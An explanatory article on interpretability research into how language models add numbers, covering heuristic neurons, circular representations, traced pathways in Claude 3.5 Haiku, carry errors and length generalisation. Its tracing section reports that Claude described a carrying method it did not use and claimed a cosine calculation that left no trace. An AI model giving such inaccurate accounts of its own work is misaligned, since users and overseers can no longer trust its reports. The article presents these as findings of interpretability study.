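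Gemma also did better when the two numbers were equally long. It got 48 per cent of sums right when both numbers had seven digits, but only 22 per cent when the first had six and the second seven. The second kind of sum is no harder for someone adding column by column. Gemma may do worse on it because the model partly matches digits by counting from the left, which pairs units with units only if the numbers are equally long.

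### Whether different rankings mean different algorithms

Sun argues that a model with a general grasp of addition could swap the two numbers before adding them, so it would use the same edges and be equally accurate in either order. It could also break a long sum into shorter ones and reuse the same parts for each. Gemma showed some reuse within clusters. The most important edges for adding two seven-digit numbers overlapped heavily with those for two eight-digit numbers, but not with those for a two-digit and a seven-digit number. Accuracy also fell smoothly within clusters but abruptly between them.

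However, a part's importance can change with the length of the numbers even if the method stays the same. When an eight-column ripple-carry adder adds two-digit numbers, the gates in its five leftmost columns always output 0, so replacing their values with those from another two-digit sum has no effect. With eight-digit numbers, the same gates are essential. Ranking the gates by importance would therefore give very different results at the two lengths.

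The correlation also counts every edge equally. Most of the 79,000 edges probably matter little for any given sum, and chance differences in their order can lower the correlation between two subtasks that rely on the same few hundred. In a separate test on questions about sport, Sun split one dataset at random, and the rankings from the two halves did not match perfectly. They matched better when the prompt made the models reason step by step.

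Sun accepts that different rankings can belong to the same procedure, but doesn't regard this as a defect of the measure. A model that does the same thing with several sets of parts is more complicated than it needs to be, and learning theory gives reasons to expect such models to generalise less well. Instability can therefore be a sign of likely failures whether or not the algorithms differ.

Instability isn't always bad, either. Sun tested another small model, phi-1.5, on logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not", "True" and "False" never changes its value, yet the model's edge rankings changed significantly and its performance fell by 40 per cent. In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the value. The rankings changed for these expressions too, but performance held up much better, as one would expect if the model was responding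 to a real difference between the problems.

The addition results are good evidence that Gemma has no single procedure that works reliably at all lengths, but much weaker evidence that it has five procedures.

### Rules of thumb and circles

To find out how a language model adds, researchers have to examine what its individual parts compute. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic by combining many narrow rules, a "bag of heuristics", rather than by following a general algorithm or recalling stored answers. In Llama 3 8B, their main example, they found a circuit that accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance on problems it answered correctly. Only about 200 neurons in each of the later layers had to work normally.

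Many of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of answers in that range. Others respond when the first number is even. For 226 − 68, several such neurons each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the highest-scoring answer. An automatic test matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to a pattern of this kind. Disabling all the neurons for one pattern lowered accuracy on the problems that fit it by an average of 29 percentage points, from a baseline of 95 per cent. But people drew up the list of patterns, as Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge, so the model might group problems differently.

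Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark proposed a more unified method in 2025. According to *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025), the pair found that language models place numbers on a generalised helix and add them with the Clock algorithm. A helix winds like a spiral staircase, so a position on it can record both a number's remainder (the angle) and its rough size (the height).

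Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, traced circular representations to particular neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. They asked the model questions such as "What month is six months after August?" The model computes 6 + 8 = 14 and then converts 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months on a circle with 12 positions, where moving six places from August would lead directly to February.

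Both methods give the same answer, so Feucht and colleagues needed interventions to tell them apart. When they copied part of the internal state from the August question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, but never a month. Such swaps gave the predicted sum in over 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high. Copying from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to produce February. The internal state also differed between 9 and 21, although both stand for September.

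In the layer where the two numbers are combined, 28 neurons perform most of this computation. Disabling them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the other neurons in that layer's MLP block left it at 86 per cent. The model uses the same 28 neurons to add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. They form groups whose activity repeats every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and each group narrows down the answer, as the circles did in modular addition. For example, the group with period 5 cannot distinguish 14 from 4, 9 or 19, but the group with period 20 can.

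These findings conflict less with a bag of heuristics than the names suggest. A neuron that responds to every fifth sum looks like a narrow rule on its own and like part of a circle when viewed with the rest of its group. Nikankin and colleagues argued that circular features were only part of the mechanism, and the work on 28 neurons in one layer doesn't refute that.

Neither study reveals much about long numbers. Language models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and Llama 3 fits any number below 1,000 into one token. Nikankin and colleagues used only such numbers, and Feucht and colleagues added numbers up to 100. The largest period they found is also 100, so all six groups respond identically to numbers exactly 100 apart. This may be why 14 sometimes became 114. Feucht and colleagues suspect they missed some neurons with longer periods, because most of the drop in accuracy from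 95 to 86 per cent came from sums of two large numbers.

Questions about months become harder as the sums grow. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered all questions with sums of at most 12, but only 36.3 per cent of those with sums up to 96. Accuracy does not show whether the model adds wrongly or fails to convert the sum into a month. The swaps by Feucht and colleagues suggest that it often fails at the conversion. On questions the model answered wrongly, such as twenty months after October, the swaps recovered the correct sum 63 per cent of the time.

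How a model divides numbers into tokens can also affect which method it learns. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) examined models trained only on addition. If the answer spans several tokens, the model has to compute each piece as a sum modulo 1,000, and it develops circular representations. If the whole answer fits into one token, several strategies work, and the paper found that the representation depended on the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights during training.

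### How one model adds 36 and 59

Anthropic's researchers followed a single sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from October 2024. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a second network that imitates the model with more interpretable units, called features. They traced which features influenced which, then checked their account by intervening on the original model. For 36 + 59, they found two paths that run side by side:

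- A rough path combines "about 36" with "about 60" and concludes that the sum is near 92.
- A last-digit path combines "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" and concludes that the sum ends in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough path can be off by as much as four and the answer will still be right, because the last digit corrects it. Neither path carries a 1 from the units to the tens the way a ripple-carry adder would.

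*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes these paths as complementary parts of one computation. Neither path could produce 95 alone, whereas each half of the hand-made XOR network could give every correct answer by itself.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got its answer, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. They traced the answer again within this conversation and found the same features as before. The explanation was partly right, since one path combines the 6 with the 9, but they found nothing that corresponds to carrying the 1.

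Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that the mismatch may arise because the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to learn to add without being shown any internal steps. Since the answer was correct and the explanation described a valid method, someone who saw only these two outputs could reasonably have inferred that the model used the school method.

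Lindsey and colleagues say that the tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model does, so it could have missed a carrying mechanism. But an intervention supports the last-digit path. The feature that combines 6 with 9 is also active when the model completes a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, published in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with one that combines 9 with 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

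The steps a model writes down sometimes match its internal computation. Anthropic reports that when Claude worked out the square root of 0.64 step by step, its internal features included the intermediate step it had written down, the square root of 64. When asked for the cosine of a large number, Claude wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of it.

### What errors reveal

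A wrong answer can be more informative than an explanation, because different methods fail on different problems. For example, if Claude's rough estimate were too far off, its answer should be wrong by 10 but still have the correct last digit. A model that failed to carry from the tens to the hundreds would be wrong by 100.

Language models write an answer from left to right, but carries travel from right to left. To write the first digit of 147 + 255, a model must work out whether a carry will arrive from the middle column. The middle digits add up to 9, so this depends on the units. Baeumel and colleagues proposed that models predict the carry from the next column alone. Under this rule, the model adds no carry if the digits in that column add up to 8 or less, and adds one if they add up to 10 or more. If they add up to exactly 9, it has to guess.

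The proposal was tested on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, which write one digit per token, with 100 problems for each kind of carry. Both models had trouble with the first digit when the middle digits added up to 9, whether or not a carry reached them, and did well otherwise. A mechanism that tracked carries all the way from the units would not be expected to fail on just these problems.

The internal evidence supports the same conclusion. Baeumel and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read the answer's last digit from the models' internal states while the models were writing the first digit. The classifiers were right less than 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing.

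The errors show where the models are weak, but the overall accuracy fits the simple rule less neatly than Baeumel and colleagues suggest. They calculate that the rule should get the first digit right in 97.4 per cent of cases, close to the 97.1 and 98.0 per cent they measured for Gemma and the 94.6 and 97.5 per cent for Mistral. But their calculation treats all 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely, when 10 of the 100 possible pairs of digits add up to 9. Guessing in those cases should therefore give about 95 per cent accuracy overall. Gemma did better than that, so it probably also gets some information from beyond the next column, which the simple rule doesn't use.

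Llama 3 has a similar weakness, although it writes three digits at a time. In 111,382 + 111,634, a carry starts in the tens column, passes through the hundreds and changes the thousands digit, which is in the first token of the answer. Accuracy on that digit dropped sharply on such problems, but not when the carry started in the hundreds column.

Looking one column ahead is less useful when adding more numbers at once. With four numbers, the carry can be anything from 0 to 3, and the next column doesn't determine it in 30 per cent of random problems, compared with 10 per cent for two numbers. Accuracy on the first digit fell as Baeumel and colleagues added more numbers, roughly as their rule predicts, though it fell further than predicted with eight or more.

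Errors like these rule out a method that always works out the full carry before writing the first digit. They don't show which neurons compute the sum, because any mechanism that ignores the same columns would make the same mistakes.

### Beyond the training lengths

Longer problems can distinguish methods that give the same answers on all shorter ones. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, written with leading zeros, as in 49+07=056. Column-by-column addition has 200 possible steps, one for each pair of digits with or without an incoming carry, and this data contains all of them. A model that had learned to apply these steps to any column could add numbers of any length.

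| Problems | Example | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit sums, as in training | 49+07=056 | 92.0% |
| The same range of numbers with an extra zero | 049+007=0056 | 0.08% |
| Three-digit sums with no carry into the hundreds | 241+320=0561 | 0.02% |

The figures are averages over five training runs of the standard model. The sharp drop in its accuracy in the second row shows that it had tied what it learned to particular positions in the text. Shintani then added sums with the extra zero to the training data. This raised accuracy on such sums to 44 per cent, but the model still got every three-digit sum of the third kind wrong.

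Part of the reason was that the training data were ambiguous. When two numbers below 100 are added, the hundreds digit is 1 if the tens column carries and 0 otherwise, so "write the hundreds digit" and "write 1 if there is a carry" give the same answer on every training problem and differ only for larger numbers. In a related version of the model, Shintani found that the hundreds position behaved like a carry signal. Adding examples chosen to separate the two rules reversed this preference for the carry rule, but repeating the same number of ordinary examples did not. Accuracy on three-digit sums still reached at most 4.5 per cent, because the models often got the later digits wrong. Further training aimed at that problem raised accuracy to between 54 and 70 per cent, depending on the carries involved.

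In an experiment from *Rational Transductors* (2026), a standard transformer learned to add 20-digit numbers but got no sums right with 100-digit numbers. The model therefore hadn't learned a method that works at every length, but the result doesn't show which part was missing. The model may have handled carries badly, or it may have had trouble with text positions that didn't occur in training, as Shintani's models did.

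A second model in that experiment had a component designed to learn finite automata. For decimal addition, an automaton needs to remember only whether there is a carry. This model got every test sum right, with numbers up to 1,000 digits long. The tests don't guarantee correct answers for longer numbers, but if the model has learned this automaton exactly, the adder's proof by induction also applies to it and covers every length.

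Without such knowledge of a model's structure, more training data may not help. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, in general, no algorithm can learn transformers that stay correct at every length. Even for one restricted class of transformers, any such algorithm would need training strings of exponential length.
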